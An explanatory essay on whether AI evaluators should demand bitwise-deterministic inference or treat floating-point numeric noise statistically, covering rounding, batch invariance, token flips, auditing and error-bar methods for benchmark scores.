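# Should AI evaluators require bitwise-deterministic inference or treat numeric noise statistically?

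## What numeric noise is and what "deterministic" can mean

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, using items such as mathematics problems or harmful requests that the model ought to refuse. The evaluator runs the model on every item (called *inference*) and scores the answers. A second evaluator who runs the same model on the same items can get different answers, even with all intended randomness switched off, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total depends slightly on the order in which the software adds the numbers. On a shared server, that order changes with the number of other users.

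*Numeric noise* means differences in a model's computed values that come from rounding and the order of arithmetic rather than from intended randomness. *Bitwise-deterministic inference* returns exactly the same bits for the same request under stated conditions. Some researchers want evaluators to require it, while others would accept the noise and include it in the error bars. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know where the noise comes from and that people in this field use "deterministic" in at least four senses.

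### How scores become text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one score, a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has the logit z_i, its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

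*Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The software divides the logits by a setting called temperature before applying the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on a few tokens. Temperature zero conventionally means greedy decoding. An evaluation that uses sampling will produce a somewhat different score each time, and that spread is the *sampling variance*. A sampled run can still be repeatable with *seeded sampling*, which records the seed, the number that the random number generator starts from. The generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.

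*Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent et al., 2025) reports that none of five hosted models consistently gave the same outputs when configured to be deterministic and run ten times on eight tasks. Under greedy decoding, the same weights and prompt should produce the same output, because the same token should have the largest logit every time. But a hosted service can change for other reasons, such as an unannounced update to the model, so this result alone doesn't show that the arithmetic caused the differences.

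Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a cleaner experiment. The lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to arithmetic routines whose rounding does not depend on server load, all 1,000 completions were identical.

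### Where the noise comes from

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with roughly two or three decimal digits of precision. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can only represent numbers spaced 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart, and anything in between rounds to the nearest one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the spacing, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

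Floating-point addition, which computers use for numbers of widely differing sizes, is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), whereas in ordinary addition they are always equal. A finer format such as 32-bit FP32 helps because the two orders can then give the same total, but Yuan and colleagues show that even in FP32 the last bits of the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depend on the order.

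Every logit is the result of a long chain of such sums, many with thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) computes these sums with small programs called kernels. A kernel can add up a long sum in one go, or it can split the sum into pieces, total them in parallel and combine the results. Which method is faster depends on how much other work there is. Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*. A large batch can keep all the processor's cores busy with whole sums, but with a small batch some cores would stand idle unless the software split the sums among them. The batch size therefore affects how the terms are grouped, which affects the rounding, and it depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

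Thinking Machines Lab argues that numeric noise in language models does not come from GPU cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, although many accounts blame this. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives results that are identical to the last bit. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whole models on several kinds of NVIDIA GPU and reached nearly the same view, describing the outputs as "deterministic but non-invariant". The exception was a few kernels for models with weights compressed to integers, which add partial totals in the order they arrive. Cankaya also found that the number of other requests in the batch could affect the output, but their content never did. This may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on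 verifying inference, points out that the choice of sub-network can depend on the other requests in the batch.

For any one batch shape, the rounding errors normally repeat exactly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) therefore describes the noise as a small set of arithmetic paths, and the user can't control which one a request takes. In the paper's tests on a small Qwen model, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same error statistics, which suggests that all three took one path. With sequences of 512 tokens, the noise disappeared at every batch size tested, but with 384 tokens it disappeared in batches of 32 and affected more than half of all steps in batches of 8 or 16. An evaluator who checked only at 512 tokens would have wrongly concluded that the setup was free of noise.

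### One flipped token

Most of the time, numeric noise doesn't change the text, because the leading token's score is usually far enough ahead that a difference in the last few bits can't change which token leads. Noise can change the chosen token only when the *logit gap*, the difference between the scores of the two leading candidates, is small. Such a change is a *token flip*.

Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which the most likely next token changed with the configuration (the hardware, software versions, number format, parallel layout and batch sizes under which a model runs). In one configuration, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. These probabilities imply a logit gap of about 0.125 in the first configuration and almost zero in the second. The difference is a single rounding step, because 0.125 is the distance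 between neighbouring BF16 values for logits between 16 and 32, as *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) explains.

Khan and R looked for such near ties systematically. They ran the small model Qwen3-0.6B one token at a time on a single prompt, then compared the output with the output from three other ways of running the same computation, including a batch of four prompts. All 296 first divergences they collected had a logit gap of 0.375 or less, while the median gap over all positions was 3.12.

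Flips are rare per token. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that changing the batch size flipped between 0.3% and 1.3% of decoding steps across five models and three benchmarks. Even so, a long answer will probably contain at least one flip. If flips occurred independently at 0.5% per step, a 1,000-token answer would have less than a 1% chance of containing none.

A single flip can change the rest of the output, because every later token then follows a different context. Chu and colleagues stop counting at the first flip for this reason. In the Feynman experiment, the first fork was harmless, since Queens is a borough of New York City, but further forks among the 992 texts that took the common branch brought the total to 80 versions. In a mathematics problem, the fork may occur at the choice of method, which can change the final answer and therefore the benchmark score.

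### Four senses of "deterministic"

The weakest guarantee is *run-to-run determinism*, which means getting the same result when someone repeats the whole computation exactly, including every other request in the batch. Ordinary inference software mostly has this property already. Khan and R reran their one-prompt reference on 60 prompts and no outputs changed, but putting prompts into batches of four changed 104 of 150 outputs. Run-to-run determinism is therefore of little use on a shared server, where users can't control which other requests are batched with theirs.

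That user needs *batch invariance*, which means that the result for one request does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. The kernels that made all 1,000 Feynman texts identical have this property because they add up each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. Two widely used open-source inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a *deterministic mode* that enforces batch invariance but usually slows inference. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels the feature as beta.

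Getting identical bits across hardware and software versions is a third kind of determinism, which batch invariance does not guarantee. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, even with the right settings, results repeat only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. NVIDIA makes the same distinction in *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* (2026), which describes a library routine for sums with a setting called "run_to_run" and a stricter one called "gpu_to_gpu". For language models, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of addition in a model's linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens, and got identical bits from those layers on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. Their kernels don't cover the rest of the model, including attention.

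Cooper and colleagues also encountered divergence that looked like numeric noise but had nothing to do with arithmetic. The prompt template of one Llama model inserts the current date, so test runs that went on past midnight sent the model different prompts. In some comparisons between GPUs, this alone caused divergence on up to 37.6% of prompts, where otherwise there would have been none.

The fourth sense concerns no individual output at all. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, call it distributional reproducibility: repeated runs give different texts, but the frequencies of the various outcomes, and so the success rates, stay the same. A model could have this property with no two answers alike. Conversely, a machine could return the same bits every day for a year while a different GPU, just as consistently, returned others. (Joshi and colleagues list a looser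 goal besides, semantic stability, where only the meaning or the task outcome has to hold.)

A claim of determinism therefore means little without its conditions. *BlockLock* (2026), which describes a scheme for running models in batches of fixed shape, gives a good example of stating them. It claims that a request's logits are bitwise identical regardless of the other requests in the batch, for a fixed deployment, and it defines "deployment" to include the hardware, software versions, precision and batch size.

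### Greedy decoding is a separate choice

Inference is deterministic if the token probabilities are repeatable. Setting the temperature to zero only controls how the software picks a token from those probabilities, though people often treat "temperature zero" and "deterministic" as synonyms.

| | Arithmetic varies with server load | Batch-invariant arithmetic, same configuration |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy decoding** | Texts can diverge at near ties: 80 versions in Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 runs | One text every time: 1,000 out of 1,000 identical |
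| **Seeded sampling** | The random draws repeat but the probabilities shift, so texts can diverge | The same seed gives the same text; other seeds give other texts |

The bottom right cell surprises people most. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by the group behind SGLang, describes how to achieve this combination. The standard sampling routine did not repeat reliably under batching, so the developers wrote one that derives its randomness from each request's seed. With this routine, the same inputs and seed always yield the same sample, even at temperatures above zero. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, recommends giving each request its own seed to get answers that are both varied and repeatable.

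In the bottom left cell the seed is not enough, as the "know"/"have" example shows. One simple way to sample is to give each token a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, then pick the token whose stretch contains a random number. Suppose "know" comes first and the recorded seed produces 0.48. In one configuration "know" covers 0 to 0.4975, so the software picks it. In the other it covers only 0 to 0.4664, so the software picks the next token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these shifts in probability over 50 runs per setting and found them significant only for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. Near 0 and 1 the softmax curve is so flat that a small change in a logit hardly changes the probability. Numeric noise can therefore affect sampled text in much the same places as greedy text, where several tokens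 are plausible candidates.

### The dispute

Thinking Machines Lab would eliminate numeric noise, and its essay rejects as "defeatism" the view that a system that is already probabilistic can tolerate a little more randomness. Yuan and colleagues advise evaluators with enough computing power to use random sampling, run the evaluation several times, and report the mean with error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32. Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that one repeatable answer per prompt hides the distribution an evaluation ought to measure. Cankaya would keep the fast arithmetic and record enough information to reconstruct the noise. If the operator records the hardware, software versions and parallel layout, only the batch size still changes from moment to moment. Recording that too adds one integer per pass through the model and lets an auditor *replay* the run, recomputing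 the recorded output bit for bit. This depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the server, which an outside evaluator of a commercial model may not get.

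## The case for requiring bitwise determinism

Thinking Machines Lab's essay treats numeric noise as a bug with a known cause and fix. The essay compares living with the noise to loosening the tolerance on a failing unit test, an automatic check that one piece of a program gives the expected result. Loosening the tolerance makes the test pass without fixing what made it fail. Developers choose to sample and can record the seed, but nobody chose the noise and no seed controls it, so the fact that language models are "probabilistic" doesn't excuse it.

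The lab also wanted determinism for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own outputs. The software that generates those outputs rounds numbers differently from the software that trains on them. In one of the lab's experiments, training collapsed partway through unless the lab corrected for this mismatch or eliminated it.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since built batch-invariant kernels for its own models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports little loss of speed and lists debugging as one of the uses. Evaluators want determinism for a similar reason, because they want to know why a result changed.

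### Tracing a changed answer to its cause

Software developers run regression tests after a change, repeating the same cases to see which results differ. These tests assume that an unchanged system gives unchanged results. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty point out that people who test language models commonly rely on greedy decoding for repeatable results, although it doesn't guarantee them.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) gives the clearest argument for determinism. The paper describes a system that uses a language model to judge whether medical device documents meet regulatory requirements. If the system's output is deterministic, any difference that appears after a change must come from that change. Otherwise, a single difference could be ordinary variation, and evaluators would have to repeat the runs to find out. Suzuki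 sent 70 prompts to one server from eight concurrent senders. Without batch invariance, the model's verdict varied on 5 of the prompts. With it, all 350 outputs matched those from a run that handled one request at a time.

Without bitwise determinism, numeric noise can hide the effect of a small prompt change. Suppose a test has 500 mathematics questions, and noise never affects 450 of the answers but makes each of the other 50 right or wrong like a coin toss. Two runs with the same prompt then disagree on about 25 questions, with a standard deviation of √(50 × ½ × ½), or about 3.5. If the evaluator rewords an instruction and this turns 3 of the 450 stable answers from right to wrong, a run before the edit and a run after it will differ on about 28 questions, which is well within the range for an unchanged prompt. The change is also hard to detect in the total score, because the edit lowers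 it by 3 while noise typically moves the difference between two runs by about 5 in either direction.

Suppose an edit to an AI system breaks three answers on a 500-question benchmark, and numeric noise makes 50 other questions come out right only half the time. Running each version five times, for 5,000 answers in total, can identify the three broken answers because they go from right every time to wrong every time. Each noisy question has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing the same, so about one comparison in twenty would falsely flag at least one of the 50. If inference were deterministic and the edit changed nothing else, running each version once, for 1,000 answers, would identify exactly the three broken ones.

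The figure of 25 is realistic for long mathematical answers. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on 200 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, using greedy decoding. Across three such pairs of runs, 4.5% to 8% of the right-or-wrong verdicts changed, which would be 22 to 40 on 500 questions. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) got about 6% on MATH-500 with a smaller model just by sending the same requests in a different order. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, reordering changed only 0.3% to 0.4%, or about 2 answers in 500, so three broken answers would be much easier to notice there.

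In Rane's main experiment, determinism did what Suzuki describes. Operators speed up their servers with features that should not change the output, such as prefix caching, which reuses earlier work when prompts begin alike. Rane switched on seven such features one at a time and graded answers to 3,380 questions from five benchmarks. With ordinary kernels, each feature changed the verdict on 1.5% to 1.8% of questions. Reordering the requests changed 1.7%, so a change of this size is not evidence that the features did damage. With batch-invariant kernels, none of the seven features changed any token.

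Storing the model's working memory of the text in 8-bit numbers, by contrast, still changed 3.9% of verdicts, so in this case the lower precision caused the changes. They did not show up in average accuracy. In one comparison under ordinary kernels, the 8-bit format turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong.

Rane also tried to catch harmful changes without determinism, with a pass-or-fail rule that compared each change with noise measured from repeated runs. The rule caught the 8-bit format, but it also failed a run in which nothing had changed. The noise estimate in that case came from a single pair of runs, and pairs of identical runs differed on 25 to 62 verdicts. Rane recommends at least three reference runs for anyone who keeps the ordinary kernels. These results come from one small model on one consumer GPU, so the rates may not carry over to larger systems.

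All of this depends on the deterministic mode being deterministic in practice. *Vosti* (2026) tested existing modes on a Llama model by computing the same logits in different ways. vLLM's mode matched in every comparison, but SGLang's, with one of its attention kernels, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading a text as a prompt and generating it token by token. Suzuki had a similar problem with vLLM after lowering a setting that controls how much prompt text the engine processes at once. With batch invariance on and eight requests running together, two runs of the same 776 assessments gave different output on 143.

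Even perfect determinism identifies only the cause of a difference. Suzuki concedes that the difference may not mean anything, since moving to another GPU model changed 30 of 650 verdicts on identical prompts. The prompt edit in the worked example has the same problem. Rane's seven features didn't change the model's input, so every close call came out the same way again. A reworded instruction changes the input on all 500 questions and shifts the logits on each, which in effect decides the 50 close calls at random again. The deterministic comparison would then list about 28 questions instead of 3. The edit caused all 28 changes, but another harmless rewording would also have caused about 25, and an evaluator couldn't tell from the list which three matter.

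### Exact checks by outsiders

An auditor who reruns a published evaluation and gets different text has to decide whether the difference is noise or whether the operator used other weights, lower precision or a different prompt. If inference is noisy, the auditor and the operator must agree on how much difference to tolerate. In Rane's tests, two runs of the same configuration differed on 62 of 3,380 verdicts, so the tolerance would have had to be at least that large. An operator could then make any substitution that changed fewer verdicts without exceeding the tolerance.

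Bitwise-deterministic inference removes the need for a tolerance for numeric noise. The operator publishes a hash of each output, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does. The auditor reruns the inference and compares the hashes, and any mismatch is a failure. *Detent* (2026) lists two projects that work towards such checks. EigenAI audits inference by running it again, and Hawkeye replays a GPU's matrix multiplications on a CPU.

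A small experiment in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) shows that exact repeatability can depend on the server. On a server the researchers controlled, 34 of 34 model calls repeated bit for bit. On a hosted service, none of 4 calls did, even with identical requests and the same seed. The service may have ignored the seed, and four calls are very few, but a mismatch on such a service can't count as evidence of tampering.

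Under exact checking, the auditor and operator have to agree on the configuration. Some differences don't matter; for example, Cankaya found that one NVIDIA software update left results on A100 GPUs unchanged. Still, an auditor with the wrong software version may fail an honest operator, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove dishonesty.

In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues that the definition of openness should include this kind of check. Copyleft licences oblige anyone who distributes a program to supply its source code. Hatta argues that this protects users only because the source code, once compiled, yields the program they are running. But when a company publishes a language model's weights, code and data, outsiders still can't confirm that the weights came from that code and data. According to Hatta, neither the Open Source AI Definition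 of 2024 nor the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework solves this problem.

The remedy would be the AI equivalent of reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the same source gets the same program, bit for bit. Hatta sets out seven requirements, most of them about training. Under the fourth, independent bodies would retrain models claimed to be open source, or at least run them again, and publish hashes of the results. Hatta wants the first four to be compulsory for artificial general intelligence in government procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine.

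Rerunning a model takes far less compute than retraining it, so inference is the easier place to start. But matching hashes show only that the published weights produce the published outputs, not where the weights came from, which is Hatta's main concern. Hatta also makes an exception for training pipelines too large to be fully deterministic. Their developers would state a numerical tolerance and a statistical test, which brings back the negotiation that exact checking was meant to avoid.

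### A grader that gives the same grade twice

Many evaluations use a second language model as a grader, because evaluators can't write a simple program to check whether an essay is good or a refusal is appropriate. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* lists this practice first among the uses that need deterministic inference. Evaluators usually can't control how a company serves its commercial model, but they can run an open-weight grader on a private server in deterministic mode. The same answer then always gets the same grade, even if the model being evaluated remains nondeterministic.

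Graders can be inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeatedly asked two older OpenAI models which of two answers was better. At the default temperature, 13% to 14% of each model's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. At temperature zero, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining inconsistency mainly to numeric noise and other provider-side effects. But the main experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, and the temperature-zero runs repeated that comparison. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore reflect a preference for whichever answer came first, which deterministic inference would not remove.

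When a grader gives scores instead of picking a winner, the noise can be tiny. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a grader score 30 answers five times each. The standard deviation of the repeated scores averaged 0.07 at temperature zero and 1.01 at temperature one. Most of the improvement in both studies came from turning off sampling, which needs no special kernels.

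A deterministic grader also repeats its mistakes. When Yagubyan reworded the grading instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. If the measured model writes new answers on every run, the grader has new borderline answers to grade, and its arbitrary decisions on them still add to the spread of scores. Determinism completely removes the grader's inconsistency only when the evaluator regrades the same stored answers, for example to confirm a published score.

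Evaluators can make the rest of the test harness, the software that runs an evaluation, repeatable by recording a run and playing it back. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records everything unpredictable in an AI agent's run, such as model replies and tool results. It can then play back some parts while running others live with new code. On six recorded failures, full playback gave identical bits in 20 repetitions without calling a model. These tests used simulated models, however, and a recording can't supply the reply to a prompt that the original run never sent, so the harness must then call a live model, which reintroduces the noise.

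### A repeatable score can be a lucky one

The main objection to all three arguments is that a repeatable score isn't necessarily a precise one. In the worked example, the 50 coin-toss questions yield 25 right answers on average. A deterministic run fixes one set of tosses. If 31 are right, every later run will also give 31, and an evaluator who sees the same total ten times may assume it has no error. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a benchmark of cultural values, makes the related point that determinism makes outputs reproducible but doesn't guarantee that a test measures what it claims to measure.

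A trivial edit to a prompt can change a model's answer. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool that makes small changes to prompts, and gives examples in which a doubled space or a typo turned a right answer wrong. Swapping easily confused words left every model's average accuracy nearly unchanged but changed about fifty of each model's answers. Repeated deterministic runs of either version would have given the same answers each time, so they would not have shown this sensitivity.

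Edits that preserve a question's meaning can change how models rank. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and found that a single kind of edit changed their order in 63% of cases. Typos, however, lowered scores across the board, which suggests that they make questions harder to read as well as randomly changing answers that were close calls.

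Xu and colleagues came to the objection through their own experiments. To learn which problems a model gains and loses through further training, they first compared an untrained model with itself. With one greedy answer per problem, the model seemed to lose 9 problems and gain 6. With 128 sampled answers per problem, it lost 1 and gained none. Sending requests one at a time cut the changed verdicts from 16 to 4 in 200, and deterministic inference would have cut them to zero. But training shifts the weights slightly, which can change the verdict on borderline problems just as rewording a prompt does, so a single deterministic answer per problem would still show meaningless gains and losses. Xu and colleagues conclude that evaluators should estimate how often the model solves each problem, and that decoding one answer more carefully is no substitute.

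Defenders of determinism can accept this and still keep the deterministic mode. LMSYS's sampling routine repeats exactly for a given seed, so an evaluator can run each question with, say, 20 recorded seeds, average the results and calculate error bars, and anyone with the same configuration can reproduce each of the 20 answers. Evaluators who prefer greedy decoding can deliberately change the hardware or engine settings, as Suzuki suggests, to see how much the results change.

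Recorded seeds also help an evaluator compare two models. The variance of the difference between scores A and B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), so the comparison is more precise when the two scores rise and fall together. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives both models the same random numbers and finds that this can reduce the number of samples needed for a reliable comparison on benchmarks.

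Deterministic inference would have helped Romanou and colleagues measure how much a prompt's wording matters. They estimate that edits to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. They treat this figure as an upper limit because they ran each version only once and can't separate the effect of the edit from variation in inference. Deterministic inference would have eliminated that variation.

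This reply narrows the original case. When an evaluator wants an average score, precision depends on the number of seeds, and Suzuki accepts that statistical consistency is enough for questions about a whole population of answers. Changing the seed also doesn't change the wording, so the evaluator has to vary that separately. Determinism still has an advantage when one particular answer matters, such as when an operator makes a change that should alter nothing or an investigator has to recreate a single harmful response.

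## The case for treating numeric noise statistically

A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, so most questions about its behaviour are about rates, such as how often it solves a type of problem or helps with a dangerous request. An evaluation estimates such a rate from a sample, much as an opinion poll does. A pollster who phones a different thousand people gets a slightly different result, and so reports a margin of error rather than phoning the same people every time. On this view, numeric noise is one more reason why answers vary, and an evaluator can handle it like the others, by repeating the test and averaging the results.

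### Two sources of error in a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics that later work builds on. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The score can vary because another sample might be easier or harder, and because the model might answer the same questions differently on another try.

Let p_i be the probability that the model answers question *i* correctly. If the evaluator asks N questions and collects K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

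Var(average score) = (B + W/K) / N.

B is the variance of p_i across questions. W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer when the model gets the same question repeatedly. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Extra answers per question reduce only the W term, while extra questions reduce both.

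In the earlier 500-question test, numeric noise decides 50 answers like coin tosses. If the model always gets 300 of the other questions right and 150 wrong, B is 0.2025 and W is 0.025. A single run then has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, and averaging unlimited reruns would reduce it only to 2.0. Deterministic greedy decoding would not reduce the single-run standard error. W would fall to zero, but B would rise by about as much because each of the 50 questions would now be consistently right or wrong.

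If the evaluator cares only about these 500 questions, B drops out and the standard error becomes √(W/(NK)). That is 0.7 points for one run and 0.3 for five, so averaging helps a lot here.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built its report NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), around this distinction. The report uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. The common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √N gives valid error bars for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

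Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates B and W separately, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. Despite the similar averages, the models were less consistent from one try to the next on the logic questions, so an evaluator would gain more from repeating those.

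Miller also suggests using the probability of the right token as the score when the answer is a single token and the evaluator can see the model's probabilities. This makes W zero without any repetition. It also makes token flips nearly harmless. If "know" were the right answer in the "know"/"have" example from Yuan and colleagues, greedy decoding would score 1 in one configuration and 0 in the other, but probability scoring would give 0.50 and 0.47.

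Longer answers have no single probability to read off, so the evaluator has to sample. Even then, noise of this size matters little at any one token. If the evaluator reuses the same random numbers in both configurations, the shift in the probability of "know" changes the chosen word in roughly 3% of draws. Two draws with different random numbers would disagree more than half the time in either configuration. An evaluator who already averages over sampling variation therefore has little reason to worry about numeric noise, provided that the noise differs between runs and doesn't consistently push results in one direction.

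### What repetition can and cannot buy

Evaluators who repeat runs can easily analyse them wrongly. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. Treating the 495 results for one model and prompt as independent observations gave a confidence interval about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, because five answers to one problem provide much less information about new problems than single answers to five problems. For a claim about those 99 problems, the same interval was about twice as wide as necessary.

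Zhou and colleagues also measured the most precision that repeated runs could add. Going from one run to infinitely many divides the variance by 1 + W/B. In an example by Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, this factor is 3, so the confidence interval shrinks by up to 42%. The factor was much smaller on real programming problems, with a median of 1.34. Unlimited repetition would therefore shrink the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that benefited most. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, and repeating those problems adds no precision.

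These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues expect a higher ceiling at higher temperatures or with more medium-difficulty problems. For tests like theirs, they advise running each problem two or three times, which is enough to estimate B and W, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. By their cost formula, running each problem more than once is worthwhile only when writing and checking a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model answer, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much.

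If repetition adds so little precision, removing all numeric noise adds even less, because the noise is only part of W. This is a good argument against requiring determinism to make benchmark scores more precise. It also counts against relying on repeated runs to fix an imprecise benchmark.

Repetition is worth much more when the evaluator compares two models on the same questions. The variance of the difference is

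Var(A − B) = (D + W_A/K + W_B/K) / N,

where A and B now stand for the two models' average scores and D is the variance, across questions, of the gap between their success probabilities. Similar models find the same questions hard, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels and D is small. The W terms don't cancel, because each model's answers vary independently of the other's.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models in pairs across many benchmarks and found that the W terms usually exceeded D. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an evaluator who ignores the pairing needs an 11-point difference for a significant result between two models that each solve about half the problems. Pairing the questions lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Under Miller's formulas, with 198 questions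 and plausible variances, going from one answer per question to ten similarly reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Even so, pairing can't make up for a benchmark that is too small. Zhou and colleagues compared models on the same problems, with five runs each, and still couldn't distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their leaderboard.

To estimate W, Wang recommends measuring how much the answers to each question vary and then averaging over the questions. This is far better than running the whole benchmark a few times and taking the standard deviation of the total scores, as many evaluators do. In Wang's simulated example, with 100 coin-toss questions and five runs, the variance of the total-score estimate is about 500 times that of the per-question estimate, even though both use the same data.

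Error bars can still omit a large source of variation, such as the language of the test. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) had four models answer questions in several languages. For Google's gemma2-9B, the typical standard deviation of scores within a language was 0.74 points across repeated samples and 0.95 across resampled test sets. The standard deviation between languages was 5.05. An evaluator who wanted to claim that the model answers questions well in general would therefore learn more by adding a language than by repeating a run.

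### Lowering the temperature is no substitute

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce W, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Doing so takes less compute than averaging repeated answers, but it can increase B. Suppose the answers to a set of true-or-false questions are single tokens, and the probability of the right one is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. W falls to zero, but B triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated answers can't reduce B.

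The average score can also change. If the probabilities are spread evenly between one third and 1, the true average is 67%, but the score at temperature zero is 75%. Wang lists several ways to reduce variation between answers and concludes that only averaging and fixing the random seed leave the expected score unchanged.

In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) tested six models on questions about compass directions. Unlike Miller, they recommended temperature zero with a fixed seed, because three repeats were then usually enough for a stable average. But the change of settings also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the larger of their two benchmarks from 55% to 59%, so an evaluator who saved repeats this way would be measuring something slightly different.

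The difference can be much larger for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, using three models and two agent programs. One model, DeepSWE-preview, fixed 31.4% of the bugs at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero with the same agent program. Another, Devstral 2, scored about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and zero, so evaluators can't apply the same correction to every model.

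Setting the temperature to zero did not stabilize the agents' scores either. Across all settings, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the spread at temperature zero was no smaller than at the recommended temperatures. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the inference software and to the environment in which the agent works, where a command may time out in one run and finish in the next. Bitwise-deterministic inference would remove only the variation caused by the inference software, while repeated runs measure the variation from both sources.

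Repeated runs also show how reliable an agent is. With the other agent program, DeepSWE-preview fixed an average of 34.4% of the bugs per run. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would fix 52.9% of them at least once in five attempts, but 15.5% in all five. A single run can't distinguish this agent from one that always fixes the same 34.4%.

### A harmful answer once in a hundred

The statistical case is strongest for rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1% of the time, a single sampled run will miss it 99 times out of 100. Repeated greedy runs will usually miss it too, because they keep returning the same answer or a few close variants.

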